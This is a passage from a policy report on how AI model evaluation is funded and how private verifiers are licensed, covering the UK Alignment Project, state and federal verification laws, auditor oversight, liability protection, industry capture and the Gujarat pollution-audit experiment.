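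Howell found that the early grants worked mainly by paying for prototypes, while the government's endorsement seemed to matter less. Companies that were short of money benefited most, which suggests that a government can achieve more with a small grant to a new firm than with a large one to a firm that already has investors.

### Whether this applies to AI evaluation

No published study appears to measure whether public money increases or replaces private spending on AI safety or evaluation. UK AISI could use the Alignment Project's records to follow the 41 shortlisted teams that it did not fund and compare their later private funding with that of the 60 winners. But 101 teams are too few to reliably detect even an effect as large as the one Howell found, and the cutoff between winners and other teams is not sharp because the funders used separate criteria. UK AISI would need to combine several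 rounds of grants.

Howell's result probably applies best to young evaluation companies, which could use a grant to build a first working test and then show it to customers and investors. It is less relevant to non-profits, which don't sell shares to venture capitalists, and to large developers, which don't need £100,000 to build a prototype.

The defence estimate is harder to use. Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest at least $400 million a year, compared with CAISSI's $10 million. Applied mechanically, the estimate implies that an extra $1 million for CAISSI would lead the two companies to spend about $17 million more each year, which isn't credible. Defence companies may invest in research partly because they hope to sell the resulting weapons to the government, but the government makes no comparable purchase when AI tests improve.

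Evaluation also has very few buyers, so an average from thousands of companies is a poor guide to what five developers will do. One developer that cuts its budget could cancel out everything the others add. A shortage of experts could also weaken the effect of public funding. If only a few dozen experts can test models for biological risks, a new public fund may hire them away from private evaluators. Total spending would then rise while the number of tests stayed the same.

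When a law requires a developer to commission a test, the developer would have to pay for it even without a subsidy, so public money for that test mostly saves the developer money. Public money is more likely to fund work that would not otherwise happen when no law or customer demands that work, such as checking whether a widely used benchmark is accurate.

Studies of research subsidies usually treat more private spending as a success, but in AI evaluation the extra money may come from the developer being evaluated. A government might sensibly pay the entire cost of a test, attracting no private money, if this lets the evaluator publish a result the developer dislikes.

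### What companies bring and what they can influence

The best argument for accepting company contributions is that developers have resources governments can't easily buy. OpenAI points out that work requiring frontier models and large amounts of computing power is often difficult for independent researchers. Cloud credits, for example, let academic teams run experiments that their own computers couldn't handle.

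Company money can pose less risk to researchers' independence when it goes through a shared fund than when it is given as a direct grant. A developer that pays a research group directly can choose a friendly one and decline to renew the grant after an awkward finding. Researchers have less reason to please the developer if it pays into a fund with a public selection panel. OpenAI's promise not to influence selection is therefore valuable, but outsiders can't easily check it because each funder may use its own criteria.

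Companies can still influence the research without interfering in grant decisions. Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, was already advising the Alignment Project at its launch, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. The advisers help guide the project's research focus, according to the UK AI Security Institute. People who know frontier models well often work for the companies that make them, so excluding all company staff would deprive the project of useful expertise. No public evidence suggests that either adviser favoured an employer or affiliated company. But the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists only Kolter's university post, and readers should be able to see his connection to a major funder.

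In its case for the grant, OpenAI also divides the work in a way that would suit developers. It says frontier companies are well placed to do research that depends on access to their models, and outsiders are valuable for conceptual and exploratory work. There are good practical reasons for this, but a government that allocated all its money this way would fund a lot of theory and gain little ability to check the companies' claims about their own models.

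Donated services create more immediate dependence. Credits for one company's cloud or model can't pay for a rival's, and model credits usually buy the same black-box access customers get. The donor can also stop giving them, as OpenAI could have done with the free credits that supported the Uhura project. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that the companies' support had raised questions about digital sovereignty, or how far a country relies on foreign technology.

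A company that contributes to research does not necessarily open its models to inspection. When the Alignment Project began, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* noted that UK AISI's tests of company models had been limited by a lack of direct access to their weights and training data. £5 million in cloud credits would not provide that access.

A government could reduce these risks by asking companies mainly for computing and model access, and paying researchers with public or charitable money. It could require donors to commit computing credits for the whole length of a project and give up any say in scoring applications. If a developer also wanted to give cash, the fund could accept it before choosing its topics and publish the amount. Some companies might then give less, which would lower the matching ratio but leave the fund with money it could spend on testing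 its donors' models.

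## Licensing private organisations to verify AI systems

A government can leave the cost and work of testing to private companies and concentrate on deciding who may do it. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes such a system. The government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every company that makes the cars must hire one of these regulators, of its own choice, and follow its rules. The regulators can use different methods. If a regulator's clients miss the target, the government can withdraw that regulator's licence.

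Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods, because a private regulator that meets the target at lower cost will win clients. A regulator could also win clients by being lenient, so the government needs the threat of withdrawing its licence to deter this.

That threat works best when the government can measure results. It can count car crashes, but an AI catastrophe would be rare. Suppose a strict regulator holds the chance of a catastrophe to 0.1% a year and a lax one lets it reach 1%. After ten years, the strict regulator has about a 99% chance of a clean record and the lax one about 90%. The government would usually see no difference in their records. To tell them apart, it would have to inspect how they work, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to find in the private sector.

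American lawmakers have mostly taken up a narrower idea, the independent verification organisation (IVO), which checks an AI system against stated criteria and reports what it finds. Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers decide which risks need checking and that standards bodies write the criteria. An IVO would therefore have less freedom than one of Hadfield and Clark's private regulators.

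### From designation to withdrawal

Kalkar and colleagues have designed a complete licensing scheme. One of their examples is an AI tutor that an education company builds on another firm's frontier model.

An independent verification organisation (IVO) needs a designation, which works like a licence, before it can check an AI system such as a classroom tutor. The body that grants designations could be a state agency or a standalone institution, but it shouldn't test AI systems itself, since it has to judge those who do. It approves each IVO for a particular kind of work, so an IVO approved to test classroom tutors can't automatically test hacking tools. At first the body would check an applicant's technical skill, knowledge of the field and quality control rather than require particular test methods, because few methods have good enough evidence behind them to be compulsory. A small firm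 could satisfy the body with written procedures and declarations of interest, without hiring a compliance department.

Before testing, the IVO writes a plan that states the question, the version of the tutor, the pupils who will use it, the methods and the evidence it needs. The frontier developer has the evidence about how the model was trained and what safeguards were added, and the education company has the usage logs and complaints. The designation body decides whether the IVO is asking for more than the question requires. A company that objects to a request must offer an alternative, and an arbitrator makes a binding decision if the two sides can't agree.

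An IVO will sometimes still lack the evidence it needs. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data about its algorithm and failed to give state auditors complete and timely records. Kalkar and colleagues would allow an IVO to report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Otherwise, a company could pass by withholding unfavourable evidence.

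The IVO then carries out the plan and labels any additional tests as exploratory. Its finding applies only to that version of the tutor and that use, so a school couldn't rely on it for younger pupils or another subject. The designation body receives the full report, and the education company receives a copy with the developer's trade secrets removed. The public receives a short statement of what the IVO tested, what it found and the limits of the finding. Regulators, courts and customers decide how to respond to the finding.

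If the IVO finds a fault, the education company can fix it and have the tutor retested, including for new problems the repair may have caused. The company can also dispute the finding before a panel of IVOs that had no part in the original test. Any unresolved disagreement stays on the record.

Finally, the designation body re-examines some of the IVO's past work. It reviews a random sample of cases, along with high-stakes ones and any that drew a credible complaint. An IVO with a minor problem gets a deadline to correct it, and one that reached an unsupported conclusion must redo the analysis at its own expense. If failures are serious or repeated, the body bars the IVO from taking new work and may revoke its designation.

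This system would be elaborate for a single maths tutor, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the necessary bodies don't exist. They also don't want it applied to every product. A company might need an IVO if it uses a model to screen job applicants, but probably wouldn't if it uses the same model to draft emails.

### What the states have enacted

Hadfield and Clark's proposal needs both a licence for verifiers and a requirement that developers hire licensed verifiers. California has created a licence but does not require any developer to hire a licensed verifier. Illinois requires large developers to undergo audits but has not set up a licence for the auditors.

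#### California

LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 and that the governor signed it on September 9, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, according to Senator McNerney's office. By the start of 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set rules for how organisations apply to become IVOs, what they have to prove, and when it can suspend or remove them. Kalkar and colleagues treat 2028 as the deadline for designating IVOs, but the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) sets it for the agency's rules, so the first IVOs could come later.

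An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of a system in operation, has staff with the necessary skills, manages conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the companies it examines. An IVO can lose its designation for ignoring appropriate standards, misleading the agency, having a conflict that impairs its independence, keeping poor records, behaving in a way that casts doubt on its integrity or competence, or letting its cybersecurity lapse.

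Each IVO must also report annually on its methods and any relevant changes to its governance or funding, but it doesn't have to include its findings about individual systems. SB 813 has no rule for what happens to past findings when an IVO loses its designation, so a customer who relied on a finding would have to decide whether to keep trusting it.

AB 1405, a companion law, covers a wider group of auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone, including an IVO, must join a public register before selling or conducting an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must tell the agency which laws it covers, which standards it applies, and why it believes its methods are accurate. The agency doesn't have to test the auditor's competence before issuing a registration number, so registering is closer to joining a list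 of traders than to getting a licence.

The rules for carrying out an audit are stricter. An auditor can't judge its own earlier work for the client, or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had a major role at the client in the subject of the audit. Its report must describe any gaps in the evidence or access it was given. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years and can't punish employees who report misconduct to the state. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The agency can also refer the case to the attorney general.

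Licensed accountants have an easier route. They count as meeting the rules on reports and independence if they follow their own professional standards, which saves them from following two sets of rules. The state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. However, an accountant's licence is better evidence of skill in checking a company's controls than in testing a model.

#### Connecticut, Illinois and Virginia

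Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, created a pilot in which the state can choose up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Companies volunteer, and those that are verified get what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases. A small pilot lets the state see how the IVOs perform before it decides whether to make verification compulsory. But, as in Singapore's pilot, the volunteers may not be typical, so a low failure rate would be weak evidence about the rest of the market.

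Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit on catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. The law doesn't name a body to designate auditors, so developers have no list of approved auditors to choose from, and a weak auditor might go unnoticed until someone challenges its work.

Virginia's HB 797, enacted in April 2026, only authorises the state's Technology and Science Commission to study whether IVOs would be feasible and useful. Ohio is considering HB 628, which would create a voluntary licence and let each IVO choose the risks it assesses. The state attorney general could revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

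| Law | Who must act | What the verifier must show | Legal effect of its finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The state agency, which must write the rules by 2028 | Expertise, suitable methods and independence | Completed audit is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells or conducts a compliance audit from 2029 | Its standards and methods, and independence during each audit | None created by this law |
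| Connecticut HB 5222 | The state, which selects IVOs; companies volunteer | Expertise in assessing systems against state standards | Supporting evidence in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Competence and financial independence | Meets the duty to be audited |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission, which studies the idea | Nothing yet | None |

California's penalties apply to verifiers because developers there are not required to hire one. Kalkar and colleagues' survey of the laws lists no penalties for Connecticut or Illinois, though the statutes may contain some.

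### The two proposals in Congress

Neither federal proposal had become law by October 2026, according to Kalkar and colleagues' survey. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require the largest frontier developers to have an IVO verify every six months that they are reducing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Department would license the IVOs, and its testing centre, CAISI, would develop evaluation methods and standards.

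The "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026" was still a discussion draft, released in June by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. It would provide for audits twice a year, with CAISI as the main licensing body. It would also override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits, except those over wilful misconduct.

Both proposals require audits and license the auditors, which makes them closer to a regulatory market than any of the state laws. Twice-yearly audits would still leave gaps. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a model about every two months, so three new models could come out between audits, or six under the annual audits in Illinois.

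A federal licence would also give CAISSI, as the centre is now called, a lot of extra work on a small budget. Because CAISSI tests models itself, it wouldn't meet Kalkar and colleagues' condition for a designation body. The White House could also pressure CAISSI over its licensing decisions, as it did over its publications.

### What supervising auditors involves

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) shows how much work may follow after a government approves private auditors. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the Enron scandal. Accounting firms that audit US-listed companies must register with it. Under the Act, the board inspects firms that audit more than 100 such companies every year, and other registered firms that audit them at least once every three years.

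Inspectors choose some of an audit firm's past audits and read the files to see whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion, but they don't redo the audits. They also examine how the firm controls the quality of its work. The board can fine a firm or revoke its registration. Sarbanes-Oxley also bans auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly bar IVOs from selling developers advice on fixing the faults the IVOs find.

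California's approach relies more on complaints. Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate an auditor after someone reports misconduct, but it has no duty to inspect auditors routinely. A developer that received a lenient audit has no reason to complain, and outsiders may never see the problem because the auditor gives its report to the developer. The auditor's employees are therefore the people most likely to report it, which makes the law's protection for whistleblowers important.

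Routine inspection costs more than a complaints page. The PCAOB's budget for 2025 was about $400 million. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). California will have far fewer AI auditors than there are audits of listed companies, so it needs far less than the PCAOB's budget. A few experienced inspectors who read a sample of audit files each year would probably find more bad work than a complaints page would.

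Inspectors also need protection from the firms they inspect. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million after the accounting firm obtained secret lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect and revised its files for those audits. AI verification has fewer specialists than auditing, and they move between the same few employers, so a similar leak is plausible.

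The PCAOB is also exposed to political influence. It is a non-profit outside the government, but the SEC approves its budget, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be able to remove the board's members at will. A similar body for AI might be able to pay higher salaries than a government office, but its leaders would still depend on politically appointed officials.

Accountants also follow detailed common standards, so an inspector can tell when a firm has skipped a required step. This advantage would be hard to copy in AI verification, where an inspector examining a test for a model's hidden abilities would have much less to compare it with.

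### Whether a favourable finding should protect a company in court

SB 813 originally offered developers much more legal protection. In the version of March 2025, the attorney general would have designated private certifiers, and certification would have been a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless the defendant caused the harm intentionally. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't recover damages from the company or the developer.

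The committee argued that the defence would also discourage companies from looking for problems. A company that found a fault in its certified product and ignored it might later have to explain why, while a company that never looked would be hard to accuse of intending harm.

An invented example shows how different levels of protection could change a developer's decision. After certification, its engineers find a fault that would cost $3 million to fix. The fault adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost other people $500 million, so the expected harm is $5 million and the repair is worth making. The developer, however, compares the $3 million with the damages it expects to pay:

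expected damages = 1% × $500 million × chance that the victims win in court

| Effect of certification | Assumed chance that victims win | Expected damages | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | $4 million | Fix the fault |
| A court may consider it | 70% | $3.5 million | Fix the fault |
| The court presumes that the developer took care | 50% | $2.5 million | Leave the fault |
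| Complete defence | 0% | $0 | Leave the fault |

Whether the victims can overcome the presumption depends on what they can discover. If they obtained emails in which engineers discussed the fault, they would probably have a much better than even chance of overcoming it.

Supporters of legal protection reasonably reply that a voluntary scheme has to offer developers something. Verification costs money and may reveal a fault that somebody could use in court. If protection persuaded many more developers to submit to serious tests, those tests might prevent more harm than the weaker threat of lawsuits would allow. A group of academics and civil society experts who backed the original bill argued that it would encourage companies to meet up-to-date safety requirements while technology moved too quickly for ordinary agencies to keep up.

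The committee thought trust might be enough of a reward, since customers and government buyers may prefer a certified product. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers who represent injured people, added that a company could already tell a court it had followed good industry standards. The group wanted courts to be free to ignore a certifier's standards if those standards were poor.

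The bill's author first agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which victims could rebut with evidence. Digests of the bill's successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the presumption had been removed by June 2026. Under the enacted law, a court can consider that an audit took place under a standard the agency has identified, but the audit doesn't decide the case. The Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do something close to this.

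California's final position seems right for now because verifiers can't give enough assurance about a frontier model to justify taking away a victim's claim. The argument for legal protection is also much weaker where verification is compulsory, as in Illinois, because developers don't need a reward for doing what the law requires.

The federal discussion draft also protects IVOs from being sued for carelessness. Without this protection, a single claim over a model it tested could bankrupt a non-profit with a few dozen staff, and few organisations might apply for a licence. But the protection leaves the licensing body as almost the only one that can punish a careless IVO. That would be easier to accept if the body inspected IVOs regularly instead of waiting for complaints. Congress could also cap the damages, which would keep some pressure on IVOs without bankrupting them.

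### Verifying systems before standards exist

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy, 2026) describes how hard it still is to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* reports a related complaint about California's auditor register from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, which told lawmakers that the audit industry was still developing and that audits were expensive.

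In June 2026, SB 813 still included a state commission that would publish minimum standards for complying with the law and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond its requirements, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). IVOs would have been the auditors able to assess systems against the advanced standards. The enacted law drops the commission. Instead, the Government Operations Agency draws on existing standards, and each applicant proposes its own methods. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only where suitable ones are available.

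This flexibility lets the agency see several methods before it settles on one. But two IVOs may test for the same risk in ways that can't be compared, and a developer could hire the one with the easier test. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted California to work through established standards bodies instead, which can produce widely accepted rules, though perhaps too slowly to keep up with new models.

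In 2024, Anthropic argued for starting early on the grounds that nobody yet knew the right standards and people would learn by building a testing system and seeing how it performed. The Assembly committee reported that by June 2026 Anthropic was calling for compulsory testing. Kalkar and colleagues also prefer to start in stages. An IVO would begin with questions it can answer reliably and take on others as researchers validate the methods.

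An IVO can already check whether a developer ran the tests described in its safety policy, kept the records and fixed the faults it promised to fix, so a licence limited to those checks would be useful now. But an IVO can't reliably certify that a model has no hidden dangerous abilities, so a licence that let it declare a model "safe" would give customers confidence that the science doesn't support.

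The government can also test the verifiers while the standards develop, and models with planted abilities are only one way to do so. Forensic laboratories give examiners cases with known answers, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding similar cases in an evaluator's routine work. An evaluator that doesn't know which cases are tests can't save its best effort for them. Hiding tests would be easier with a chatbot than with a frontier model that a developer has to train specially, but the results give a designation body firmer evidence than an applicant's description of its own methods.

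### The risk that industry captures the verifiers

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, hoped to become one of the certifiers the bill would create. It told the Senate committee that probably only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise. Opponents doubted whether anyone except perhaps Fathom could qualify. Under the 2025 version, applicants would have audited their own independence from the AI industry. The attorney general could not have changed an applicant's plan and would have had to designate at least one certifier, however weak the applicants were.

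The enacted law gives the state more control, since the agency now sets the criteria and can remove an IVO over a conflict of interest. Industry still has a formal part in writing the criteria, because the agency must set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. TechNet had warned that rules written without industry might not work in practice, which is a fair point about technical details. Competing engineers may also expose one another's attempts to gain an advantage, but they are less likely to object to a weak standard that would save all of their employers money.

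Capture can happen without a deal or a bribe. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, careers and ideas about which risks matter, so they may overlook the same problems. AB 1405 addresses part of this by barring people from auditing work they recently did for the client. However, it no longer includes a 12-month ban on taking a job with a company after auditing it. An auditor can't look for such a job during the audit but could apply the day after it ends, and someone who hopes to be hired may be reluctant to write a harsh report.

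Qualified evaluators are few, and with a longer ban some would refuse audit work that closed off their best future employers. A six-month ban for the people who lead an audit might be a sensible compromise. Verifiers' independence also depends on how many there are and on the rules for who pays and assigns them. Inspections by the designation body could catch some of the leniency that these rules fail to prevent.

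Government testing doesn't avoid the problem, since public institutes hire from the same companies. Licensing at least allows a second verifier to contradict the first, but that only helps if the second has access to the same model and can publish what it finds.

### Catastrophic risks and everyday systems

Kalkar and colleagues object to the current laws and bills mainly because these focus on frontier developers and catastrophes. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business. Testing whether the underlying model can help make a bioweapon doesn't show whether an employer's hiring software rejects disabled applicants.

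Kalkar and colleagues cite a bill that Anthropic has proposed to Congress as an example of this narrow focus. It would have the government act only when an evaluation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, one in which a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Faulty hiring software could harm thousands of people without coming close to that threshold.

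The objection fits the federal proposals and Illinois better than it fits the other states. Connecticut's pilot assesses AI systems against standards the state can write for ordinary harms. California's definition of an IVO covers any AI system or model, and its auditor register covers compliance with state law in general. Kalkar and colleagues show these differences in their survey of the laws, but their criticism treats the laws as heading in the same overall direction.

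Starting with frontier developers also makes sense. Only a few companies train frontier models, mistakes could harm people who never chose to use the models, and no existing agency routinely checks for such harms. Thousands of companies use AI to hire people or talk to customers, and many already answer to employment, consumer or medical regulators. If each of these uses needed its own verification, the few available evaluators would have little time for anything else. Kalkar and colleagues accept that a company's own tests or existing rules are sometimes enough. Two of them also run a project that develops tests for AI in everyday use, so they have some professional interest in a wider verification market. Frontier evaluators have a similar interest in a narrower one.

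Lawmakers could help everyday users without ordering thousands of new audits. Kalkar and colleagues want frontier developers to share information, under security rules, with IVOs that examine products built on their models. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give certain information to companies that build on those models. If an American law imposed a similar duty, an IVO hired to check the hiring software could learn how the developer had tested the underlying model and which weaknesses the developer knew about.

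## Who pays and who chooses the evaluator

A licence can show that an evaluator is competent, but a competent evaluator may still go easy on a developer that could hire someone else next year. It can do so without lying, by accepting a narrow question, stopping its search early, or describing a serious fault in mild words. The temptation depends on how much the evaluator would lose by writing a harsh report.

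### When candour pays

Suppose an evaluator finds a fault that its client would rather keep out of the report. If the evaluator plays the fault down, someone may find out and punish it. If it reports the fault fully, the client may leave. An evaluator that cares only about money gains from candour when:

chance of being caught × penalty > chance of losing the client × value of future work

In an illustrative case, the client's future work is worth $10 million to the evaluator, and a harsh report adds 30 percentage points to the chance of losing it, so candour costs the evaluator $3 million on average. If outsiders catch only one lenient report in 20, the penalty for leniency must exceed $60 million to make candour worthwhile. A small non-profit couldn't pay that, so the most it can lose is its licence and all its future work. If those are worth $25 million, candour is worthwhile only when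 outsiders catch more than 12% of lenient reports.

The condition also applies to evaluators that charge nothing. They still need the developer to let them test the next model, and they may value that access as much as a fee. But many evaluators chose this work because they worry about AI, and some would report the fault even if doing so hurt them. So the condition describes the pressure on an evaluator but can't be used to predict what each one will do.

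### The Gujarat experiment

Economists used factories in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when this pressure changes. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured the pollution. The system already had safeguards on paper, including that auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

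Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different system for two years. They took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
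- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the rest earned 40,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these plants, without telling the auditors in advance or passing the results to the regulator.

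Under the old system, the audits were misleading. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were just below the limit, compared with 19% in the colleges' measurements. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper audit cost, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

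The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly on the plants assigned to them than on the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come simply from picking better auditors. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still put 39% of plants just below the limit for smoke particles, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

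Plants under the new rules also polluted less on average than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants and mostly from water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raised the estimate. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings lowered it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

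The regulator's enforcement practices help explain why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. It seldom threatened to close plants slightly over the limit, but it usually took severe action against those that exceeded it more than tenfold. Since honest reports changed behaviour only at plants that risked severe action, honest reports on AI models might achieve much less where no public body can act on them.

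### Which parts of the reform worked

The experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment and repeat checks each contributed, because all three began together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test them one at a time.

The researchers could say a little more about accuracy pay, which began a year later. When it started, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, after allowing for earlier trends. This suggests that accuracy pay made auditors more honest, but they didn't randomise it, so something else may have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence for repeat checks. Once the colleges began visiting plants under the old system, audit firms that had just had a visit reported more accurately on those plants.

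Duflo and colleagues expected the parts of the reform to depend on one another. An auditor paid well from a central fund can still skip the work if nobody checks the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when colleges check the readings.

The candour condition can account for this temptation if the money an evaluator saves by skipping work is added to the right-hand side. The table keeps the earlier illustrative numbers and assumes that a careless test saves the evaluator $2.5 million.

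| Arrangement | Chance of being caught | Expected penalty | Expected loss of work | Saved by a careless test | Does honest work pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, few checks | 5% | $1.25 million | $3 million | $2.5 million | No |
| Developer chooses, frequent checks | 20% | $5 million | $3 million | $2.5 million | No |
| Neutral body assigns, few checks | 5% | $1.25 million | $0 | $2.5 million | No |
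| Neutral body assigns, frequent checks | 20% | $5 million | $0 | $2.5 million | Yes |

With other numbers, one change could be enough. For example, if checks caught 25% of bad reports, evaluators would earn more from honest work even when the developer chose them.

Such checks would be harder to run on AI, except for benchmarks. The colleges could sample the same chimney with the same instruments. But if a second team testing an AI model finds a dangerous ability that the first team missed, the first team may have been lenient or unlucky.

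Random assignment needs adjusting for AI evaluation too. A pollution auditor can quickly learn what matters about a textile plant, while an AI evaluator may need weeks to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where auditors must first learn a lot about the client. That seems right for frontier AI, as long as the developer can't end the assignment early.

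Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the Gujarat reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They caution that these figures rest on strong assumptions and that the results might weaken over a longer period if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Four ways to pay for AI evaluation

| Who pays | Who usually chooses the evaluator | What a candid evaluator could lose |
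|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The contract and access to the next model |
| Philanthropic donors | The evaluator and the developer, by agreement | Access to the next model, or a donor's support |
| Government | A public agency | The next public contract, and access where testing is voluntary |
| Developers, through a pooled fund | A neutral body | Little, if developers can't leave the fund |

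#### The developer pays

When a developer pays the evaluator, testing can begin without a new law or public money, but the developer may shop for a lenient evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate packages of mortgages, and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

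The comparison is inexact because banks needed the ratings to sell their securities, while few buyers yet demand a particular evaluator's approval of an AI model. If buyers began to demand it, a favourable report would be worth more to the developer, and the pressure on evaluators would grow.

#### Philanthropy pays

Charitable funding takes the evaluator's fee out of the developer's control. One recipient is AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits of frontier AI. Its founder, Miles Brundage, is a former head of policy research at OpenAI and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million when it launched, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies.

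Those donors have their own interests. An insurance business could gain if audits become common, and people who give money because they fear AI may prefer alarming results to reassuring ones. A group with many donors can risk disappointing one of them, but it still needs the developer's goodwill to test an unreleased model. Donations can also stop, so they are a poor basis for tests that a law requires every year.

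#### Government pays

Public funding works best when the government also chooses the evaluator and receives the results, as the European Commission does with its contractors. An official endorsement alone achieves much less. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that the US institute authorised Scale AI in February 2025 to assess models on its behalf. Developers could decide whether to take the test and whether to share their results with the government, so they could keep a bad score private. Scale AI might also have to judge its own customers, because its main business is supplying training data for AI.

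Governments can choose an evaluator without paying for it. Kalkar and colleagues point to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which can order an independent review of a financial firm. The firm always pays, but the authority can appoint the reviewer itself instead of leaving the choice to the firm. A regulator could use the same power after a serious AI incident, even if it didn't yet have the money or staff for routine testing.

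#### Developers pay into a pool

In a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, Garcia and Siegel Singh want Congress to create a federal Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards and collect fees from AI companies that opt in. It would also assign an auditor to each audit, so developers would still pay for audits but wouldn't choose who carried them out. The fees would also help new auditing firms enter the market.

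The opt-in fee is the weak point because a developer that expects a bad result can stay out, and one that has just received a bad result can leave. With five developers paying equal fees, the clearinghouse would lose a fifth of its income if one left. The risk of losing a client would therefore shift from the evaluator to the clearinghouse.

According to The Decoder, Brundage believes that large businesses might require audits before buying AI for critical work, and that insurers might require them before writing a policy. If these businesses and insurers accepted only audits assigned by the clearinghouse, developers would have a commercial reason to stay in it. Otherwise, Congress would need to make the fee compulsory.

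### How a compulsory pool could work

Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory fee. They argue that developers create the risks, profit from the products and know most about the dangers, so they should bear the cost instead of taxpayers or users. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. An AI developer's fee would depend on the number of model families, the size of any changes and the complexity of the tests. The developer would pay in advance, so it couldn't withhold money after a harsh report.

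A fund administrator would collect the fees and pay the evaluators. It would operate under the body that designates evaluators but have its own governance, in which neither developers nor evaluators could take part. A public body would approve its budget. The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

- routine evaluations
- a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations
- grants for new evaluators and shared methods
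- public reporting
- administration and oversight
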